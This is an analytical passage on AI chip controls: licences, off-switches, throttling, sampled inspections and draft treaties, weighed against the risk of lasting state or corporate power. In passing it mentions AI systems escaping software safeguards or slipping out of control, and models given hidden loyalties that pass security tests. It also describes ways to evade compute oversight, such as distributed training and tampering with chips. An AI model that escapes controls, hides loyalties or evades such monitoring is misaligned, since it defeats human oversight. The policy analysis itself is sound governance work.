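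### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Stopping a chip also stops any harmless work on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict a chip's use of its own fast memory, mainly to defend against an AI system that has escaped its software safeguards. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, cutting one of four memory resources to an eighth reduced the speed of language models by up to 80%, while six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing mostly slowed much less.

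The simulations covered models answering users, so the effect on training is untested. An 80% cut in speed would also be a weak barrier to a rich developer. The run of 10²⁶ operations would take 150 days on 39,000 chips instead of 30, but the developer could still finish in 30 days by using five times as many chips. A design from RAND, an American research institute, slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its speed, which would stretch the run on 39,000 chips to more than eight years.

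### How ready the designs are

Intel already sells licences that unlock certain features of its processors, through a service called Intel On Demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites this as a precedent but calls research on licensing AI hardware "nascent". Intel's licence only has to deter customers who want to avoid a fee, whereas controls on AI chips may have to withstand a government's attempts to bypass them.

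Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies, including a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. They also found that AI chips generally lack a separate region reserved for security, and that chipmakers rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their products. Some products' security records have improved, notably the iPhone's, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

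The caution in both papers is more persuasive because their writers take chip controls seriously. Kulp worked on both, and Petrie co-wrote the first.

Ansari rates off-switches, on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured Petrie's security blocks or tested them against physical attack. Using estimates from CNAS, Ansari expects development to take between eighteen months and four years, followed by about four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began now, enough chips would be in use between about 2032 and 2034. Governments could impose such controls because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari roughly guesses that this concentration could erode by 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

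### Tampering by a state

A chip licence has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed practical physical attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025, and that a full fix requires new hardware. It also reports that tightly guarded data centres are better protected, but this does little for a licensing scheme because the guards work for the owner, who might want to tamper with the chip.

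According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia's security features are not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

A state with a good semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips. But training a frontier model takes many thousands, and Ansari thinks it implausible that even a very capable state would alter them one by one. The greater danger is a weakness shared by every chip, such as a design flaw, which the maker usually cannot repair after manufacture, or a back door inserted before the chips leave the factory. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

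Because perfect protection is unlikely, Ansari suggests aiming for chips on which inspectors could see signs of tampering, similar to how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. This could deter a government that wants to appear to keep an agreement, but it won't deter one that has openly abandoned the agreement, and such a government may not admit inspectors at all.

A stronger measure is a sealed enclosure that erases the chip's keys when its sensors detect an intrusion. Engineers would have to remove a lot of heat from the enclosure without weakening the seal, and false alarms would be expensive. If each chip in a cluster of 39,000 had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would lose about eleven chips a day until someone restored their keys.

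### Stolen and lost keys

Chip controls also create a new target for thieves, the key that signs the permissions or orders. The effect of a theft depends on the design. If chips stop unless licensed, a stolen key lets the thief issue unlimited licences, and the failure is hard to notice because every chip keeps running. The thief cannot shut chips down with the key alone, because the real key holder can keep issuing licences.

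If chips run until they receive an order to stop, the same theft is far more dangerous, because one forged order could disable every chip that accepts the stolen key. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the computing power now sold, so a single key for all its new chips could soon put a large part of the world's AI services at risk. Hospitals, banks and government offices that relied on those services would fail together.

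If someone destroys every copy of the key used to sign licences, nobody can issue new ones, and all the chips that depend on that key stop working within one licence period. The shutdown is permanent if the public key is built into the silicon. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from either theft or loss, and so would requiring several parties to sign each licence.

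Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the owner's designated chips approve the licences while an outside party monitors the requests. The outside party would learn which chips were in use but could not stop them, so neither could a thief who stole its credentials. The owner would still need to protect the designated chips from sabotage.

The key that signs firmware matters as much as the one that signs licences. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so a firmware update can replace it if the matching private key is stolen. But whoever signs the firmware could also remove the licence check, substitute another party's key or make the chip refuse to run. Nvidia signs the firmware for its own chips, so it would have this power whoever issued the licences. The 2025 design fixes the public key in the silicon, which prevents the chipmaker from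 replacing it later but also means it can't be replaced after a theft.

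## The case for chip controls: preventing uncontrolled AI development

Licences and off-switches for AI chips are mostly still designs, but many researchers want governments to develop them. These researchers fear that someone will train an AI system that nobody can control, and they doubt that a law or treaty alone would prevent it.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a data centre training a model for medicine looks the same from outside as one training a model for cyberattacks. Both use the same chips and differ at most in their code and data. A government that fears the attacks has to forbid both or find a way to check what the chips are doing. Law-abiding companies would obey a limit on training, but criminals, careless companies and rival governments might not, especially if they thought nobody would notice. Even developers who would all prefer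 to spend longer on testing may rush, because none of them can check that the others are waiting.

Chips offer a way to check on AI development, since the most capable models still require thousands of them and few companies make them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They think chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because engineers design them and can write firmware that locks a chip if it crosses a forbidden border, even long after its sale.

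The international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but a halt to AI training might have to come much faster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that AI systems that do AI research could produce vastly better successors within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with today's methods. They also think a halt in one country would achieve little, because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They therefore want governments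 to work out how to check and stop training everywhere before any leader decides on a halt.

How persuasive this argument is depends on how likely the reader thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI eventually outperforms people at every task. Someone who shares the majority's lower estimate may still want export rules to work, but that requires much weaker controls.

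### Inspecting a sample of chips

Shavit's scheme would monitor chips without disabling them. The firmware would briefly pause each chip at random times and copy whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. The timing would be random so that the owner couldn't swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only that copy. The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, its settings and several intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that account for them.

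To test a transcript, the two sides would re-run short segments of the training on computers that both trust, so the inspector would never see the model or the data. A developer who wanted to cheat would have to invent a training history that ends in the weights the chip recorded. Shavit thinks this may well be very hard, but nobody has proved it, and researchers have fooled an earlier method that the scheme builds on.

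Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and an inspector wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations that lasts thirty days. At full speed, the run would occupy about 3,900 of the chips, or 3.9%. If each chip records its memory once every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,900 would hold evidence of the run by the end. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.7% chance of holding evidence. The chance of finding none in n chips is 0.963 to the power n, which falls below 10% at n = 62, so the inspector needs to check 62 chips.

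In general, the inspector needs at least ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) chips, where p is the desired chance of detection and q is the chance that a single chip holds evidence. A record is incriminating only if the chip made it after the run passed the limit, so the 10²⁵ operations in this example are all beyond the limit. The developer could go well past the limit before the inspector had a good chance of noticing.

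Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of this size. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the estimate depends heavily on the limit. At a limit of 10²⁴, a forbidden run could use a tenth as many chips, and the same job would take about 2,300 inspectors.

### From inspections to draft treaties

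Shavit left governments to decide what to forbid. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model and a limit on how fast the finished model may run.

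Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. The chip supply chain suits such an agreement because many of its steps have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Scher and Thiergart asked in 2024 how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. Their plan starts with locating the chips through inspections and cameras or signed location reports, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips had done, and the other side would check enough of it to rule out a forbidden run. For the company with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3.9% of a month's capacity, so the register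 would have to account convincingly for more than 96% of the chips' time.

Inspectors could check the register by re-running samples of the declared work. They could also check that chips are grouped in pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Such a pod could still send text to users, but it could not efficiently exchange the partial results that a large training run produces. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe needed years of research, but they stress that access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who can enter the building and count the chips does not need a signature from each one.

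*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (September 2025) relies more on the chips themselves. Its goal is a "Compute Pause Button" that would make forbidden training technically infeasible as well as illegal. Besides the renewable budgets of operations, it proposes identity checks for large cloud customers, a worldwide register of chips, and production quotas like those the United States sets for controlled drugs. The strongest version would seal each chip in a box with a small supervising processor. The processor would attach a receipt to each partial result the chip passed on, recording how much computation had gone into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, even if thousands of chips had worked on it.

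These sealed boxes would need several years of research. A government that wanted controls sooner would have to accept licensing through firmware, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates as having low resistance to tampering.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask for less. They would use firmware updates to make chips report their location, lock if they are in a forbidden country and require regular authorisation to keep running. Chips could also be limited to connecting only to chips on an approved list, or to training models only with explicit permission. These controls target terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain a superpower, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on its rivals' threat to sabotage any project that might lead to domination or loss of control, and they mention "joint off-switches" only in passing.

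The MIRI draft is the strictest and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues admit that this would sacrifice useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule, although they think the present course also carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

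### Export rules, treaties and a halt

The same mechanism can serve several of these plans, but how strong it must be depends on the aim. Export rules work if they make diversion expensive. If location checks and licences disabled nine in ten smuggled chips, the smugglers' customers would have a tenth of the computing power, which would be a good result even if thousands of chips got through. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their firmware features are "not intended to achieve perfect security". One government can impose such features on the companies under its jurisdiction.

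A treaty needs stronger evidence, because a suspicious government has to believe it even though its rival controls the building, the chips and perhaps the factory. The evidence also has to arrive in time for a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term breakout time for how long a country would need to carry out a forbidden activity. A secret cluster of 39,000 H100s, running at 30% of peak speed, would need about a hundred days for 10²⁶ operations, so monthly checks would leave time to respond. A cluster of a million H100s would need about four days. Verifying a treaty does not strictly require either side to be able to switch off the other's chips.

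A worldwide halt is the hardest aim to achieve, because one exception may be enough to defeat it. If controls covered 95% of the world's chips at the end of 2025, the remaining 5% would still equal that cluster of a million. A halt also has to work against owners who refuse to cooperate, and off-switches look most useful in that case.

A government can, however, cut the power to chips in known buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the reliable last resort once every chip is in a monitored facility. In its scheme, on-chip controls mainly make a complete shutdown unnecessary, because they let permitted work continue and leave inspectors with less to do. An off-switch adds the most where no willing government can reach the building, but those places are also the hardest to bring under control.

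### Chips already in use

Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. The problem has since grown. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to a named company. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's public search for large data centres identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, although a government with inspectors and spies could find more.

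Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 30% of peak speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could take four days to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Supporters reply that most owners would declare their chips when their countries joined an agreement, and that the rest would have to be found only once. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden chips will matter less as they age. This is a good reply for an agreement that lasts many years, but it is less reassuring about the first few. Every year of delay also adds more chips without controls.

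### Chips from Chinese factories

A licence in Nvidia's firmware has no effect on a chip from China's Huawei. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas such as lithography, and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both may be right if Chinese engineers can design good chips that Chinese factories struggle to make in large numbers.

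Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that these chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The plan they describe would halt production wherever inspectors cannot track the chips. But China does not need to hide its factories, and halting production there would take Beijing's consent.

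Chinese output therefore limits what American chip controls can achieve, and pressing too hard may tighten that limit. A game-theoretic study that Ansari discusses found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own industry. Even a small share of the world's chips can do a great deal of computation. A tenth of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over a month at 30% of peak speed.

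The MIRI draft deals with this by making the United States and China joint leaders of the agreement, each with the right to verify the other's compliance independently. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead appeal to China's interest in keeping chips away from terrorists, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Both proposals rely on diplomacy because American firmware cannot solve the problem.

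### Falling compute needs

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, is far more capable than the original GPT-4. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, a limit on training computation that covers every dangerous run today will miss some dangerous runs in a few years.

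Koopmanschap and Barten look for each policy's "breaking point", the size of training run below which it stops working. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones can continue at almost any size, though at a higher cost, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. As training runs get smaller, the search for hidden chips fails first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave little paperwork.

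*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a model matches earlier ones on broad tests with less computation. This would work only after someone had demonstrated the improvement, so a developer who kept it secret would escape the lower limit.

The MIRI draft includes a safety margin, since 16 H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed a hundredfold, those chips could train an equally capable model in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research that would lead to superintelligence or undermine verification, and would enforce these limits partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

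This looks like the weakest part of the plan. A major reason to control chips is that algorithms are so hard to control, yet the success of the chip limits depends on controlling algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores how to check limits on AI research, acknowledges that its methods could be used for harm and that its findings could help evaders.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They say that keeping dangerous AI from terrorists gives governments time to protect critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, but is not a permanent solution.

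### Training across many sites

A developer might also avoid attention by dividing a training run among many small data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work by Google DeepMind in which training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips and produced comparable models. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which is easy to miss in ordinary network traffic. Ansari also cites a RAND calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Jobs that small would need no approval under the MIRI draft.

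These methods threaten the restrictions on connections between pods and reduce the need for large, visible buildings. They affect controls on individual chips much less, since a chip's licence expires on the same day whether it sits in a huge data centre or a rented office. Scher and Thiergart cite the spread of such training as a reason to prioritise tracking chips over buildings, and to monitor even fairly small sites.

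Because inspectors cannot visit every site, distributed training strengthens the case for putting controls in the chip, provided the owner cannot defeat them. Adding up the computation done across chips also becomes more important with distributed training.

### Waiting for new hardware

Ansari estimates that chips with the strongest controls will not be common until about 2032 to 2034, even if work begins now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites a forecast that leading laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If these forecasts are roughly right, the strongest controls will probably come too late for the period that most worries their supporters.

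Supporters answer that a halt could begin with older methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shipment tracking and data centre inspections as high in technological readiness, and gathering chips into declared data centres as medium. It rates location tracking by the chips themselves as low, which may be too pessimistic given the successful demonstration on H100s. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would likewise start with continuous physical access to the chips, and on-chip mechanisms would later allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections.

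Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be technically sufficient for the chips it covers, but they leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A halt in 2027 would depend mostly on sales records, inspectors and control of the electricity supply. Licences and off-switches would matter more if the halt had to last for decades, as the MIRI draft envisages.

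## The case against chip controls: lasting control by a state or a firm

A halt that lasted for decades would require someone to hold power over the world's AI chips for just as long. Opponents of strong chip controls think this power could turn out worse than the AI systems it would hold back. They expect lasting control to grow out of tools that officials built for a narrow purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the US government track exported chips and disable them remotely. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls this proposal "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America".

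### From a licence to lasting power

The argument starts from the fact that AI chips have many uses. One H100 can read medical scans and help to plan an air raid, so whoever can stop the chip can stop either job. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of the company's GPUs. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose controls, and some machines on its list, such as game consoles, do not contain data-centre chips, but the list still gives a fair idea of how widely one company's processors are used.

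In 2026 a country that lost its AI chips would suffer, but its people could still do most of the work. Ten years later, AI systems might write its software, route its freight and fly its drones, and the people who once did these jobs might have retired or moved on. In that case, losing the chips would mean losing much of the workforce and part of the army at once.

Suppose also that the key holder wants a concession worth 1% of the country's yearly output and hints that licences might lapse. If a lapse would cost 0.5% of output, the country should refuse even if it is sure the threat is real. If the country depends on the chips so deeply that a lapse would cost 30%, even a faint threat is effective, because giving in costs less than the expected loss once the country sees more than a one-in-thirty chance that the key holder means it.

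Licences also let the key holder target specific users. Each licence covers a single numbered chip, so the key holder could refuse a newspaper and renew the licences of a bank in the same building. By contrast, a naval blockade hurts bystanders and allies, which limits how often a government is willing to use one. Refusing a licence also requires few people to cooperate. To jail an opposition leader, a government needs police who will make the arrest, but a licence lapses if one official does not sign.

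The key holder would have a strong reason to exempt its own chips. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an article in Oxford's *St Antony's International Review*, Vipra points out that if the United States can impose controls on all advanced chips, nobody else can verify that it isn't also making chips without them, or that it hasn't kept a back door into the monitoring for itself. With such an exemption, the key holder could stop everyone else's AI systems and keep its own running, without fear of others doing the same to it.

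By then it might be too late to undo the arrangement. People have got rid of bad governments through elections, courts, strikes, revolts and foreign pressure. If AI does most of the work, a strike would do the rulers little harm. The opposition's lawyers and organisers would rely on chips that run only with the rulers' permission, and so might any foreign state that wanted to help. A country could try to build its own chips, but that takes years, and the licences on its existing chips would expire within days or weeks. The key holder could also refuse licences to the data centre where the country's engineers were designing the replacement.

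The argument needs all of these steps, and the one most open to doubt is that countries will come to depend on licensed chips. Millions of unlicensed chips are already in use. Supporters of a halt see them as a gap in enforcement, but to someone worried about lasting control they look like a reserve. They would weaken a threat to cut off licensed chips for some years, until they wear out or fall too far behind. A second supplier, such as Huawei, would also reduce the key holder's power over any country free to buy from both.

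### Chips and uranium

Supporters of controls often compare AI chips with enriched uranium, which governments already restrict without much complaint about tyranny. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, argues that the comparison fails. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Governments can monitor the fuel without monitoring what homes and factories do with the power.

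AI chips are a general-purpose technology with many legitimate uses, so tight control would intrude on the privacy and freedom of everyone who depends on them. After months of looking for a technical way to block only the most dangerous uses, thedavidsj concluded that there probably wasn't one.

This objection is weaker against rules that only count computation. A ban on training runs above a very high limit would directly affect a handful of companies, not people who use chatbots. The objection is much stronger against rules that require an authority to judge a computation's purpose or that cover small clusters. The MIRI draft allows nobody to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, which would affect many universities and ordinary businesses.

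Chips differ from uranium as a tool of coercion even more than the post suggests. A country that cannot buy uranium has time to adapt, because a reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and it can burn gas or build wind farms instead. If a country's chips stopped working within days, it would have no substitute and no time to adapt.

The main complaint in the post is that advocates of a slowdown often weigh a large risk of catastrophe against only a short delay in the benefits of AI, which leaves out the risk created by the method of slowing down. There, thedavidsj sees a risk of a permanent authoritarian society, especially when democracy is already in decline, and thinks this could be worse than no future at all. But thedavidsj still accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

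Suppose, using invented numbers, that controls cut the chance of an uncontrolled catastrophe from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 3% to 6%. The controls are worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, because the total risk falls from 13% to 10%, but not if permanent tyranny is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. The post gives no figures, but thedavidsj thinks such a regime probably creates significantly greater risks than it prevents.

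### Why a regime might never fall

The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, which is a reason to doubt that a future one would be permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan examines why in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The Nazis fell only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions starved. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because later leaders were no longer willing to accept the hardship, and they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its elite loyal by cutting itself off from the world, but it would then fall behind its neighbours, who might eventually overthrow it.

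Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate rose to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1% if the number did not fall at all. Caplan presents these figures as guesses, and *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, judges the risk to be much lower than 5%. The effect of the number of countries on his estimate bears directly on chip controls. A world government would have no neighbours, and a single key holder for the world's chips could have some of the same effect even if every country kept its independence on paper, because no country could pull ahead of the key holder or safely show that another way of life works better.

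Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for world government, though he conceded that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. A totalitarian regime might also be bad at preventing doom. People under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An engineer in such a state who noticed an AI system slipping out of control might well keep quiet.

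Caplan thinks better surveillance would do little by itself to make a regime last, because police terror already worked well enough. The rulers' main problem was succession, since nobody could be sure what a new leader privately believed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI systems as capable as people could remove such problems. These systems could preserve a ruler's aims exactly, because digital copies with error correction do not degrade, and could pursue those aims for millions of years. If officials suspected that the current systems had drifted, they could restart an earlier copy and consult it. The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it assumes an institution too strong for any rival to overthrow. Controlling the licences for every rival's chips would be one way to become that strong.

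A small group might reach such a position even in a democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) note that people seizing power have always needed many others to help, any of whom could refuse. A head of state who replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need that help. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that pass security tests and are then used by the army. Officials with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to design weapons, hack opponents and plan strategy.

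None of these routes requires chip controls, but a plotter who held the keys to such controls could disarm the people most likely to resist by stopping the chips their AI systems run on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That safeguard would lose much of its value if a single key could stop the chips used by all of those suppliers.

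### When a government abuses the power

A government could use chip controls as leverage over foreign buyers. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warns that users at home and overseas would worry that Washington could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. It adds that American politicians would be outraged if another country tried to build such a feature into products Americans use. The think tank is also concerned about American chipmakers' sales, but its point about reciprocity doesn't depend on that concern.

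Vipra expects governments to find new domestic uses for the controls, just as police departments adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. A government that can monitor and stop computation could use this power against any activity it finds inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a company that competes with one it favours.

The controls might fail at their original purpose and still leave this power in place. China has answered American export rules by investing in its own chips, and India, China and the European Union all support RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Vipra thinks that hardware controls would speed up this separation. The countries that Washington most wants to restrain would then be outside the system, while the people still inside it would be monitored. This is a serious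 objection to the case for enforcement, but it makes lasting control less of a worry, because no one would hold the keys to every country's chips. That would reassure a foreign government with a choice of suppliers more than a dissident whose own government holds the keys.

### When a company abuses the power

A company might want the same power to earn more money. Vipra draws on *The End of Ownership* (2016), in which the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz describe how sellers of digital goods began to license them, then claimed the right to delete or control what customers had paid for. Software locks on films, music and devices have made it hard to switch suppliers and have concentrated markets. An operating licence would extend this arrangement to chips that cost around $30,000. The buyer would own the hardware and pay for its electricity, but someone else would decide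 whether it ran.

A chipmaker in that position could raise the price of renewal once a customer had built a business around its chips. It could also refuse renewal to a start-up that threatens its largest customer. Vipra worries about new competitors in a market that is already very concentrated, and about university researchers who want to train models in directions the chipmaker or the government dislikes.

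Overcharging is much less serious than tyranny, and competition law is meant to address it. Corporate control could last if the government came to rely on the company. A regulator that uses AI for legal research, accounting and inspections would struggle to discipline a firm that could cut off those systems. The firm would not need to threaten anything illegal, since its contracts might already allow it to refuse renewal.

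Safeguards against abuse by a chipmaker can make abuse by the state worse, and vice versa. A legislature might require the company to get a regulator's approval before refusing a licence. The regulator would then have a say over every chip, and a later government that captured the regulator would inherit a working off-switch. If the legislature instead barred officials from accessing the keys or records, the company would refuse licences out of public view, and a customer whose chips had stopped might have no court to turn to.

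Encryption that hides a dissident's work from the police also hides a company's secret training run from inspectors. Dividing the market among more chipmakers would give each one less power over users, but a smaller company may be less able to resist an improper order from the state. Leaving out the off-switch, as Nvidia and the Center for Data Innovation want, prevents both states and firms from abusing it, but it also gives up the means of stopping a reckless developer whom local police will not act against.

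### Whether the winner of a race would rule anyway

Supporters of chip controls answer that an uncontrolled AI race may also end in lasting control. The first company or state to automate AI research could improve its systems too quickly for anyone to catch up, then use them to dominate everyone else. If so, rejecting chip controls would not prevent lasting control, and it would leave the world with no way to slow the leader before it took power.

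This reply holds only if the winner's lead lasts long enough to turn into power. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. In a footnote to the 2008 chapter, Caplan answers that modern communications make it very unlikely that the leader could keep its monopoly long enough. Scher and colleagues' estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind gives Caplan some support. But six months could be a very long time if AI systems were doing the research, and a rival who learns how a breakthrough works still needs chips to use it.

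The controls would also have to slow the leader. Export rules that the United States enforces through its own chipmakers mainly slow everyone else, and they remove the protection Caplan relied on, which is rivals' ability to copy a breakthrough. The danger of a race is therefore an argument for limits on all developers and against licences that only the leading country's rivals need.

### Whether visible chips would expose a secret project

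Supporters also argue that better information about chips could warn a country that someone is preparing to seize power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes mechanisms that let governments or auditors see how developers build AI from mechanisms that enforce rules. The supporters' argument requires only the first kind, such as location checks, which are less dangerous than off-switches. A parliament or a foreign government with access to the records might notice that a president or a chief executive was gathering a great deal of computing power for no declared reason.

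Chip location records can warn of a plot to seize power only if someone outside the plot can see them and has the authority to act on them. If only the president's office holds the records, the president can see where the opposition's chips are, but the opposition gets no warning.

The records would also have to cover what the chips are doing, because a plotter could use chips that everyone already knows about. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 7% of OpenAI's chip time in a month, so a register that accounted convincingly for 95% of that time would expose it. But putting a hidden loyalty into a finished model might need only fine-tuning, which could take the same chips about half an hour. The records could miss that, so someone has to audit the model itself, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends.

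### Whether controls could bind the leader

The most ambitious reply is that chip controls could restrain the strongest party along with its rivals. Petrie mentions chips that would run only with cryptographic approval from several parties. Under such a system, a president could not quietly license a private cluster, and no single government could start or renew a forbidden training run.

This works only if the leader's own chips contain the controls. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a rule for chips sold to foreign owners would miss most of it. Other countries would also need proof that no factory was secretly making unrestricted chips. Meeting both conditions would answer Vipra's objection, but it would probably require foreign inspectors inside the factories and design offices, which is far more than any export rule involves.

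The leader must agree to all this, and it is likely to become less willing as its lead grows. A government that is unsure of winning has much more reason to accept limits in exchange for limits on its rivals than one that is sure of winning. Vipra adds that trust has to exist before an international agreement and does not simply result from one. If that is right, licences that one country imposes on others now could use up the trust that a shared system would need later.

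A shared system could still leave most of the world without a say. Caplan, following George Orwell's novel *1984*, thinks that a few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable as one, because the elite of each would see the same misery abroad as at home. The more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one becomes free and makes the others look bad. If the United States and China restrained each other and jointly licensed everyone else's chips, neither could rule the world alone, but a small country that wanted to go its own way would need permission from both.

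## The case for privacy-preserving chips under shared control

Some researchers think an AI chip could do much of its own monitoring and enforcement, although the arguments for and against chip controls mostly assume that somebody has to watch what chips are doing and decide which may run. The chip would compare its workload with rules that several governments had agreed on, block any work that broke them and report almost nothing to anyone. Governments could then prevent a reckless training run abroad without seeing foreign companies' data, and no government could change the rules alone.

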